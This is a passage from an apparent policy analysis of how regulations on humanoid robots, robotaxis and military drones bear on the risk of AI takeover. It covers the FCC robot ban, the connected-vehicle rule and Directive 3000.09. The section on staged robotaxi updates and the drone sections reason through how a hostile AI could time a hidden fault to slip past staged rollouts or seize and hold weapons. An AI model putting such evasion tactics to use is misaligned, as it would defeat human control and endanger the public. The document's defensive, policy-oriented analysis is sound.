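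*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes a channel that the maker deliberately built into the G1. The robot sent data about its physical state and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds without its user's knowledge or consent, and it could receive updates and commands in return. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could survey other systems and then prepare to attack them. They nonetheless call the robot's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, which suggests that other commercial robots may be less secure. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company that benefits from such findings.

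These results are good evidence that outsiders can take over humanoids now on sale, but weaker evidence of what anyone could do with the robots, because many of today's humanoids are in laboratories and none runs AGI. Sending data to the maker doesn't prove hostile intent, since many connected products do it. The connection that sends this data matters for AI takeover because it also carries commands.

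### The American ban on foreign robots

On 27 July 2026, a group of American agencies convened by the White House sent separate findings on foreign-made robots and foreign-made power inverters to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio. The next day the FCC added both to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the law required it to do so once the agencies had made their findings. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and products on the list can't get it.

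The agencies' reasons overlap with RAND's. They warned that attackers could manipulate what a networked robot does, use it to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" it. They also objected to depending on foreign suppliers. They cited a case in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

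The ban covers far more than humanoids. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves over the ground, operates at a distance from any human operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including its docking station. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands. Many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers fit that description. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, medical robots, drones and connected cars, though drones were already on the list and cars have a separate rule.

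The ban also defines "foreign" in an unusual way. To escape it, a maker must build the robot in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of all its parts, or 75 per cent from 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count as American. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that the place of design doesn't matter for this test. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could therefore run software written in China and stay outside the ban, even though RAND's main fear is hostile software. The Department of War asks where the software comes from only when a maker applies for an exemption.

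Under the ban, shops can keep selling robots the FCC has already authorised and owners can keep using theirs, according to an FCC fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Ma (2026) reports in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that Unitree told investors its main existing products remain authorised for sale in the United States. Those presumably include some of the models in which researchers found flaws.

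The ban could have made these older robots less secure, because the FCC's rules would have stopped makers from changing a listed robot's software, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the ban, the FCC suspended that restriction until at least 1 January 2029 for updates that protect consumers. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the FCC first gave for an existing robot in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

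Makers have until 1 January 2028 to ask the Department of War for an exemption. They must disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States. The first exemptions, in September, went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and ANSCER, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) explains that these exemptions have no end date as long as the companies keep to their plans and the products pass updated vetting. Five more companies, including one from South Korea, had exemptions by 26 October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026).

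Moving a factory may make it harder for a foreign government to tamper with the hardware, but it doesn't repair a flaw in the software. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some people see the ban more as protectionism than as security. The emphasis on American production gives their view some support, although the security problems are real. President Trump's proclamation of 28 October has similarly mixed aims. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports that the proclamation orders trade talks on imported robots, raises the possibility of tariffs or quotas, and considers incentives to build more robots in the United States. Even if a quota limited imports, the incentives would add to the number of robots in the country.

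### Limits by supplier and limits by capability

The FCC's ban and RAND's rule would often treat the same robot differently.

| Robot | American import ban | RAND's rule of least capability |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese humanoid with strong hands | Keeps it out, unless the maker gets an exemption | The maker would have to justify the hands, strength and computer |
| The same design, built in the US with 70 per cent American parts | Allows it until the threshold rises in 2029 | The maker would have to justify the same features |
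| New Chinese vacuum cleaner weighing 4 kilograms | Keeps it out, unless the maker gets an exemption | Would usually allow it |
| Chinese humanoid authorised before the ban | Allows it | Would depend on whether the rule covered older models |

A limit by supplier makes sense if the main danger is a foreign government that can order its companies to tamper with their products. It is fairly easy to enforce, because officials can check invoices and factory addresses, but it doesn't cover an American maker whose AI misbehaves. In *AI 2027*, the AI that takes over is American, and so are many of its robot factories. A limit by capability would apply to those factories too, but officials would first have to agree on how to measure dexterity and how much of it a household needs.

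For now, the ban may hold back humanoids in the United States more than any of RAND's measures would. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), so the ban should slow the arrival of new models until American makers expand, which the government wants them to do. In the meantime, laboratories will probably pay more for robots, and Chinese analysts quoted by Ma warn that American robotics research could slow.

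Congress has so far also preferred limits based on supplier. The GUARD Act, which members of both parties introduced in June, would require security agencies to review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill targets humanoids from foreign adversaries. The FCC's ban names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to target China.

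### China's export controls and draft standards

China has introduced restrictions on legged robots based on their capabilities, but only for exports. From 29 December 2026, companies need a licence to export legged robots that meet certain criteria. These include a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, a range of 15 kilometres, a jump of 60 centimetres and the ability to climb a 30-centimetre obstacle, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). The criteria also cover weight, communications and tolerance of extreme temperatures.

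The criteria mostly describe mobility and don't measure the other two features that worry RAND, dexterity and computing power. Ordinary steps are less than 20 centimetres high, so a robot could reach every floor of a house while staying well below the climbing threshold. The speed threshold could be evaded in the way Vermeer and colleagues describe. Depending on how officials measure speed, a maker might set the top speed to 19 kilometres an hour in software, and the buyer could later remove the limit.

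Reports disagree about whether the controls cover humanoids. Rediff, which cites China's state-run Global Times, says they exclude two-legged robots that can't be assembled into a controlled system. The Straits Times describes them as curbs on advanced humanoids and reports that Unitree's shares fell as much as 9.2 per cent. UBTech, another Chinese maker, said the controls wouldn't directly affect its business. Either way, the controls don't limit how many robots China itself uses.

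China's draft rules for its own market are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a week of public comment on a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). It also sought comments on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including some on humanoids' electrical and mechanical safety.

Under the proposed ethics standard, a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was on, and makers couldn't design it to encourage emotional dependence. A one-touch switch would let users turn off the robot's emotional mode, but not the robot itself. Each robot would also have a unique code that nobody could alter.

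The code would probably help most against a takeover, since a government can't recall, cap or even count robots it can't tell apart. Preventing emotional dependence might help a little, because an owner attached to a robot may hesitate to switch it off. The mechanical safety standard could help more than either if it limited speed and force in hardware, but the ministry has so far only proposed writing it.

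Production is moving faster. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The half-year figure is far above the roughly 7,000 sales the International Federation of Robotics counted worldwide in 2025, though the Chinese count may include smaller robots and unsold stock. China's economic planning agency has warned of a bubble, according to The Straits Times.

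If the standards took two years to write and output stayed at 100,000 a year, Chinese factories would build another 200,000 humanoids. A later software update could change what those robots are allowed to do, but it couldn't give them weaker motors or a separate shutdown receiver.

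## Self-driving cars and the US rule on connected vehicles

Rules for self-driving cars are further along than rules for humanoids, because a few companies already run thousands of these cars on public streets. Cars are also heavier and faster than any household robot, so someone who could steer a whole fleet could hurt many people. Someone who could only stop the fleet would have less power, but could still delay ambulances. It therefore matters which of a robotaxi's outside connections can be used to move it.

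### What a robotaxi needs from outside

A robotaxi's own computer monitors the road, steers and brakes. The company sends the car software updates, detailed maps and trip orders, as well as advice from remote assistants when the computer cannot determine what to do.

| Connection | Can it move the car? | Can it stop the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Yes, by changing how the car drives | Yes |
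| Maps | Indirectly, by changing the route | Yes, if every road appears closed |
| Trip orders | Yes, to any address the car accepts | The car waits if none arrive |
| Remote assistance at Waymo | Only by advice the car can reject, or a very slow prompt | Possibly, by withholding an answer |
| Remote assistance at Tesla | Yes, directly, at up to 10 miles per hour | Probably, since assistants can take control |
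| Mobile phone network | No | Its loss can make the car pull over |

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistants. None would disclose how often its cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office. In replies his office also published, Waymo says an assistant can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car decides whether to take it. A few senior staff can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though they had so far done this only in training. Tesla's assistants can drive a car themselves as a last resort. They can also unlock its doors, reboot it and change its destination.

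An intruder with a Waymo assistant's login would have far less control than one who had taken over the update server, because the car can reject an assistant's advice. Bad advice can still cause harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The car's ability to reject bad advice depends on its software, so a malicious update could remove that protection from every car at once.

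Having too few assistants can hold up a fleet. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they asked for confirmation so often that some answers came late, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. If 1,000 cars asked 70 assistants for help at once and each answer took 20 seconds, the last car would wait nearly five minutes.

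Some of the stopped cars blocked others, so freeing one could mean moving another first, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the head of the city's emergency department complained that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves. Waymo responded with a software update for its whole fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

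Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find somewhere to pull over. Baidu's cars apparently did not do this in Wuhan. A passenger quoted by FintecDaily said customer service had blamed a network fault, which fits the unconfirmed account of a lost cloud connection.

### The Jeep recall

Long before robotaxis were common, outsiders had shown that they could control a car remotely. In July 2015, two security researchers remotely disabled the accelerator of a Jeep that a journalist was driving on a motorway. They gave a report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, on 20 July, and three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2015) called this the first recall of its kind in the car industry.

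According to NHTSA's recall notice, flaws in the cars' radios could give outsiders access to other control systems. Better segmentation could have kept an attacker who broke into the radio from reaching the accelerator. NHTSA also had to find out whether the supplier had sold similar radios to other carmakers, since their vehicles could have the same flaws.

Fiat Chrysler's phone company blocked the kind of remote access the researchers had used, and the carmaker mailed owners memory sticks with new software, according to Insurance Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Recall Highlights Cyber Risks of Connected Cars, Telematics* (2015). The block was already in place when Fiat Chrysler announced the memory sticks, but installing the software took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that the carmaker had repaired 38 per cent of the vehicles by late October 2015 and 80 per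 cent by the following July. It reached nearly 99 per cent only in July 2017, according to the 2017 report of the same title.

Wireless updates would have repaired those cars much faster, at the price of a single weak point at the maker.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian cars

The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, published on 16 January 2025, is mainly about hostile suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) explains that China and Russia can force companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services. Those governments might then use a car's components to copy sensitive data or control the car remotely. A hostile AI would also want to control cars remotely, but the rule doesn't mention this danger as a reason.

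The rule covers two systems. The first is the hardware and software that connects a car to the outside world, for example by mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The second is the software that lets a car drive itself. Officials had considered six systems, including battery management and driver assistance, but narrowed the list partly because companies and others objected that it was too broad.

The ban on software starts with model year 2027 cars, and the ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies with close enough ties to China or Russia also can't sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. FBT Gibbons' *New Restrictions on Vehicle Connectivity Systems and Automated Driving Systems* adds that companies under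 Chinese or Russian control can't offer rides in self-driving cars either. Baidu therefore can't run its robotaxi service in the United States.

Carmakers must declare each year that they comply with the rule, so they must find out who wrote their software. Jacobs reports in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* that suppliers often refuse to show their source code. Jacobs also describes a concession that let carmakers keep Chinese-written software if its owner transferred it to a non-Chinese company before 17 March 2026. The transfer stops a Chinese company from issuing later updates, but it doesn't remove anything already hidden in the code.

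The rule has begun to affect sales. Polestar, a Swedish brand owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, will stop selling new models in the United States from model year 2027, according to Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). Volvo, which Geely also owns, faces no such ban, apparently because it shares less of its technology with Geely's Chinese brands. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus from China, where the car's software is installed, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described Ford as having requested permission.

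Congress may go further than the rule. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that a proposed law would add limits on Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar cars covered by the rule from military sites starting in July 2027, apparently to stop them from collecting data about bases (Mondaq, *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*).

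The rule has a large gap for heavy vehicles. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025), officials excluded vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) because the commercial vehicle supply chain is so complex, and said they would write a separate rule for them. At the same speed, a 36-tonne lorry has 18 times the kinetic energy of a 2-tonne car.

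The rule closes one route by which an AI could gain unauthorised control of cars, through a Chinese or Russian supplier. Like the import ban on robots, it does nothing about an American company whose own AI misbehaves. It may even make American fleets larger, since excluding competitors leaves more of the market to Waymo and Tesla. Waymo, which competes with the excluded firms, supports the rule.

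### The UN rules on security and updates

Two United Nations regulations, R155 on cybersecurity and R156 on software updates, govern how carmakers protect their cars, regardless of country of origin. The European Union has required all new cars to comply since July 2024, and Britain and Japan apply the regulations too.

Under R155, a carmaker must look for risks throughout a vehicle's life, including in suppliers' parts and in the servers that communicate with the car. It must test its defences, watch for attacks and respond to them. Under R156, it must track which software each type of car runs, protect updates from tampering and check that they work with the rest of the vehicle. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

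These duties would do more than the American rule to prevent another Jeep recall, because the Jeep was sold in America and its flaw didn't involve a hostile supplier. They would offer less protection than the rule if a foreign government ordered a carmaker to misuse its own update system. Authorities certify the carmaker's procedures for up to three years at a time and can't examine every update it sends. A hostile AI used by the carmaker could follow the approved procedure and still send a harmful update with a valid signature.

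Neither regulation requires a maker to release updates in stages or limits how many cars one company may control. The United States doesn't apply either of them. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and NHTSA's advice on cybersecurity is voluntary.

### Proposals to slow or cap self-driving cars

China has imposed the clearest recent limit on robotaxi numbers. After the Wuhan incident, regulators stopped issuing new licences to prevent another mass stoppage, so companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. *La Chine autorise de nouveau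 la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was issuing permits again by late July 2026.

In the United States, most proposals would put a person in the vehicle or regulate the people who assist it.

| American measure | What it does or would do | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Federal exemption cap | Lets a maker sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year under an exemption from safety standards | Crash safety |
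| California's AB 33 (2025) | Requires a human operator in self-driving vehicles delivering goods | Jobs and road safety |
| Boston city council proposal (2025) | Requires a human operator in self-driving cars and a study of their effects | Jobs and road safety |
| Senator Markey's call for federal oversight (2026) | Sets standards for remote assistants | Safety, national security and privacy |

Senator Josh Hawley went further in a September 2025 speech, arguing that only humans should drive cars and trucks, mainly to defend workers and a human role in society. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, wants rules on how companies use remote assistance because of what happened in San Francisco. Markey is concerned partly because some remote assistants work abroad, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*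 (2026). About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines.

The federal cap hardly limits the deployment of today's fleets. It applies to vehicles that break a safety standard, such as those without a steering wheel, and most of Waymo's cars have one. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000, but it never became law. A new version was still a draft in May 2026, according to Gioino.

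None of these measures was proposed as a defence against AI takeover. The closest work is RAND's paper on hijacked robots, which includes vehicles in its scenarios. Its idea of updating robots only over a wired connection could also apply to cars, but it does not propose a cap on self-driving cars.

A human driver would nonetheless be a strong defence against both hackers and a hostile AI if the brake and steering wheel worked whatever the software did. A driver whose controls only sent requests to the car's computer would be much less useful. At $20 an hour, drivers for 100,000 cars on the road 16 hours a day would cost about $11.7 billion a year, which would remove most of the commercial reason for robotaxis. A switch that lets a passenger or police officer cut the motor would be far cheaper, but it would have to leave the brakes working and would help only if someone could reach the car.

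### Staged updates for 100,000 cars

Suppose one company runs 100,000 robotaxis, five times as many as Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. If it sends a bad update to 1 per cent of the fleet a day and stops after two days, the update affects about 2,000 cars, instead of the 100,000 it would affect if sent to all of them at once.

That comparison assumes that the fault appears within two days, that staff notice it and that they can still stop the release. Rare faults take longer to appear. After d days of updating 1,000 cars a day, the updated cars have together spent about

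500 × d × (d + 1)

days on the road. A fault that appears once in 10,000 car-days would be expected by day 4, and one that appears once in a million would be expected around day 45.

| When the fault appears | Cars with the bad update |
|---|---|
| After two days | 2,000 |
| Once in 10,000 car-days | about 4,000 |
| Once in a million car-days | about 45,000 |
| On a date set 100 days after release | 100,000 |

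An AI that wanted to take over the fleet would choose the last row. Cars would drive normally with its update until the whole fleet had it, so staging would only give reviewers more time to find the hidden instruction. The company could protect itself better by never letting more than half the fleet run the same version. Then even an undetected fault would reach at most 50,000 cars. However, half the fleet would always miss the latest improvements, and the company would have to maintain two versions. If the AI had written both, keeping them separate would give little protection.

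If only the update server enforces the schedule, an intruder who controls the server can release a file to every car immediately. Each car could instead wait a random 1 to 100 days before installing any update, with the delay built into a part of the car that updates can't change. To update all 100,000 cars at once, an intruder would then have to get past the timer in each one.

The drawback is that good updates would arrive about 50 days late on average. That is much faster than the Jeep recall, which needed nearly a year to reach 80 per cent of vehicles, but it is too slow for fixing a fault that might make a car hit pedestrians. The company would need a way to skip the wait, and an intruder would try to use it too. Requiring a second signature from an outside body, such as a safety regulator, would make it harder for the intruder to succeed. The regulator would need staff on duty at night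 who could judge an urgent fix, or it would end up signing whatever the company sent.

### What a delay would cost

A cap on robotaxis would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers, and the best evidence suggests that Waymo's are. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. An earlier study that Waymo staff co-wrote with the insurer Swiss Re found a similar reduction in injury claims over 25 million miles.

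Waymo produced or helped to produce both results, and it chose the streets and conditions in which its cars drive. But the reduction is so large that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't erase it. There are too few deaths to show how much safer Waymo is at preventing them. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over 127 million miles.

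The result also doesn't apply to other companies. Gioino reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin hit trees, poles, buses and other obstacles in a single month. Nuro told Markey that its cars had caused no crashes in 1.7 million miles, but that is far too few miles to conclude much about serious injuries. Tony Han, the head of the Chinese company WeRide, expects self-driving cars to be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade, which is roughly the level of safety Waymo already claims for its cars.

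By a rough calculation, delaying 100,000 robotaxis by a year would lead to about 75 more deaths if they prevented 90 per cent of the deaths human drivers would cause, and about 42 if they prevented half. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so 100,000 such cars would drive about 6.9 billion miles a year. At the national average rate, human drivers covering that distance would be expected to cause about 83 deaths. The true number could be lower, because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and city streets may have fewer deaths per mile than the national average.

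Crash rates are weak evidence of the danger of a hijacked fleet, since cars can drive safely for millions of miles before one malicious update makes them all endanger their passengers. Suppose such an update killed one person for every 100 cars in a fleet of 100,000, or 1,000 people. If delaying the cars for a year led to 75 deaths, the delay would have to remove a 7.5 per cent chance of that attack during the year to save as many lives as it lost. Releasing updates in stages would reduce the deaths from an attack to about 20 if someone noticed it within two days, and it would keep the cars on the road.

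A cap on each company's fleet, like a cap on each battery platform, would be a better tradeoff than a cap on the total number of robotaxis. Five companies with 20,000 cars each could provide the same rides as one company with 100,000, and a bad update at one of them would reach a fifth as many cars. The companies would need separate update systems, though, because a bad update to a shared system could reach all 100,000 cars.

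## Military drones and the rules on autonomous weapons

A hijacked robotaxi can kill people only by crashing, whereas many military drones already carry explosives. RAND would ban weapons on civilian robots, but no government is likely to disarm its own forces because an AI might take them over. Most existing rules and proposals on autonomous weapons come from the laws of war, so they concern who chooses the target and hardly mention hijacking.

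### Remote-controlled, supervised and fully autonomous weapons

A person steers a remote-controlled drone and decides when it attacks. A supervised weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does the same with nobody watching. The US defence department also recognises semi-autonomous weapons, which may guide themselves but attack only targets that an operator has selected.

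Fully autonomous weapons predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is harder to establish whether armies have used autonomous weapons against people. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can choose its own targets, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source.

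Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous often depends on a software setting. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that could carry out a whole mission alone. The company markets it for use under an operator's supervision, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve every strike. If only a software setting keeps a drone semi-autonomous, anyone who can change the software could make it autonomous, including a hostile AI that controlled the updates.

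### What a radio link gives its owner and an intruder

The link to a remote-controlled drone carries pictures to the operator and commands back. The operator can use it to change the target, call off an attack or bring the drone home. An enemy can jam the link with a stronger signal without knowing any of the drone's codes. Taking over the drone is harder if the link is encrypted, because the intruder must get the key or break into the command post.

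An enemy can't jam or take over a drone's communications link if the drone flies without one. An intruder would have to alter its software or targets before launch. But the owner can't contact the drone in flight either, so if a ceasefire begins or a bus stops beside the target, the attack goes ahead unless the drone's software aborts it.

| Design | An enemy jams the radio | An intruder controls the command post | The owner wants to recall it |
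|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control by radio | The drone follows a preset rule, such as landing | Can steer it in flight | Possible unless someone jams the link |
| Remote control by optical fibre | No effect | Can steer it in flight | Possible until the cable breaks |
| Autonomous, with a channel that only cancels | The attack continues | Can cancel attacks, or load false targets before launch | Possible unless someone jams the channel |
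| Autonomous, with no link | No effect | Can load false targets before launch | Impossible |

The battery limits what a drone without a communications link can do. One that can fly for 30 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour can travel at most 50 kilometres, and it is harmless once the battery runs out. The limit could be much weaker at sea, where a boat can drift for days while using little power. Just Security mentions an American project to build autonomous armed jet skis.

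Linked and unlinked drones also fail in different patterns. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air. If they all take orders from one command post, and an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of capturing it, the army would lose control of 10 drones on average. If the drones have no links and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, the average number of mistakes is also 10. But there is a 1 per cent chance that the intruder turns the whole linked fleet against the army at once, while the unlinked fleet would almost never make more than 30 mistakes. The unlinked fleet loses this advantage if its drones share a fault or a malicious update, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

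### The takeover argument for limits

People who worry about advanced AI have wanted limits on autonomous weapons for years. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, organised a Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. The main argument for limits is that these weapons could reduce the number of people needed for mass violence. With rifles, tanks or aircraft, killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many soldiers, and every soldier can refuse, desert or warn somebody. With autonomous weapons that target people, one person could order the killing and machines could carry it out.

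Nuclear weapons also let a few people kill a great many, but they destroy buildings as well. Drones would leave a city's power stations and factories standing, which would suit an AI that needed them. Drones might be even more useful to an AI that wanted to rule people without killing them. Dictators can fall when their soldiers stop obeying, but an AI with enough autonomous weapons would not depend on human soldiers.

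Sceptics reply that small drones have a short range, are noisy and can't get through walls, so most people could survive by going indoors. They also doubt that a terrorist group could obtain hundreds of thousands of drones. These are strong objections to the scenario of a surprise attack by a small group, but they are weaker if an AI takes over an army's drones, because the army has already bought them and people stuck indoors can't do much to resist.

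Supporters of limits also fear that autonomous weapons will start or widen wars. Two opposing swarms could react to each other faster than anyone could intervene, and each army would have a reason to make its own swarm unpredictable. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves N lives in a war but raises the probability of a nuclear war that kills M people. The change costs lives on balance if the increase in probability is more than

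N ÷ M

If drones save 50,000 soldiers' lives (N) and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people (M), then raising the probability of nuclear war by 1 in 80,000 is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure so small a change, and drones might instead lower the probability, since governments may feel less pressure to escalate when the first losses are machines. The calculation does show that the effect on nuclear war matters far more than the soldiers' lives saved.

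Few supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want to ban them all. Many warships have automatic guns that shoot down missiles, and an AI that seized those guns would gain little power over a city. The more common proposal is to ban weapons that target people and regulate those that attack vehicles or other weapons. Some supporters also hope a weapons treaty would give rival powers practice for a later agreement on AGI.

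### Remote control and an AI that can break in

A ban on only autonomous weapons would still let armies keep remote-controlled ones. *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, an undated Substack post, argues that the two are equally dangerous because an AI that was very good at hacking could take over either. If such an AI wanted to bomb the White House, it could use remote-controlled drones at nearby bases. A pilot in a cockpit would probably refuse an order to do so, however plausible it looked.

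In a single attack, a drone needs only minutes to reach a building, so an order to recall it may come too late. A shortage of pilots limits how many remote-controlled drones an army can fly at once, but it wouldn't limit an AI that could run a copy of itself for each drone.

Remote-controlled and autonomous drones differ more in a takeover, because the AI would have to keep its weapons working for months while people tried to disable them. Remote-controlled drones are easier to seize, but people could also take them back more easily. Once they knew that an AI had seized their drones, they could jam the frequency, change the keys or cut the power to the command post. None of this would stop an autonomous drone in the air, so defenders would have to shoot it down or wait for its battery to run out.

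A drone that accepts new targets by radio and carries on alone if the link fails could be more dangerous than one that does only one of these. If an intruder redirected it and the link then failed, the owner could no longer call it back. Designers can avoid this by programming the drone to delete its target or return home if it loses contact soon after receiving new orders, but an army under heavy jamming would lose many missions this way.

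The Substack post calls for a treaty banning both autonomous and remote-controlled weapons. Failing that, armies should at least keep their remote-controlled arsenals small, examine purchases more strictly, and require people to arm the weapons by hand. According to the post, this would be easier to achieve while arsenals were still very limited, but they no longer are. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A ban on remote-controlled weapons would take away the drones on which Ukraine's defence now depends, to prevent a takeover that may never happen. Requiring people to arm them by hand would weaken that defence far less.

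### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. In *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a commander could exercise that judgment by deciding in advance what a weapon may search for, where and for how long. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

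Just Security gives an example of the difficulty. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may look for the tanks one by one, because they might then be choosing targets that no person had selected.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces start using it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, but the third official changes. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

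Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development.

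The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for AI takeover because it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. A drone that could choose its own targets can avoid the senior review if it has no mode intended for doing so. Commanders need approval to use it autonomously, but that rule wouldn't stop an intruder who seized control of it. To protect against seizure, the review would have to cover everything a weapon could do after a software change.

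Other parts of the directive would help against a hostile AI. It requires weapons to be protected against tampering and hacking, and operators to have a clear way to switch functions off. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. These requirements are useful no matter who caused the fault, provided the software that enforces the limits is separate from the software an intruder can change.

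The directive excludes cyber weapons and unarmed machines, and it barely covers AI that advises commanders. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster information, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An AI that chose which targets a commander saw could influence many strikes even if each weapon complied with the directive. Human approval might not prevent this, as with an AI that advises a grid operator.

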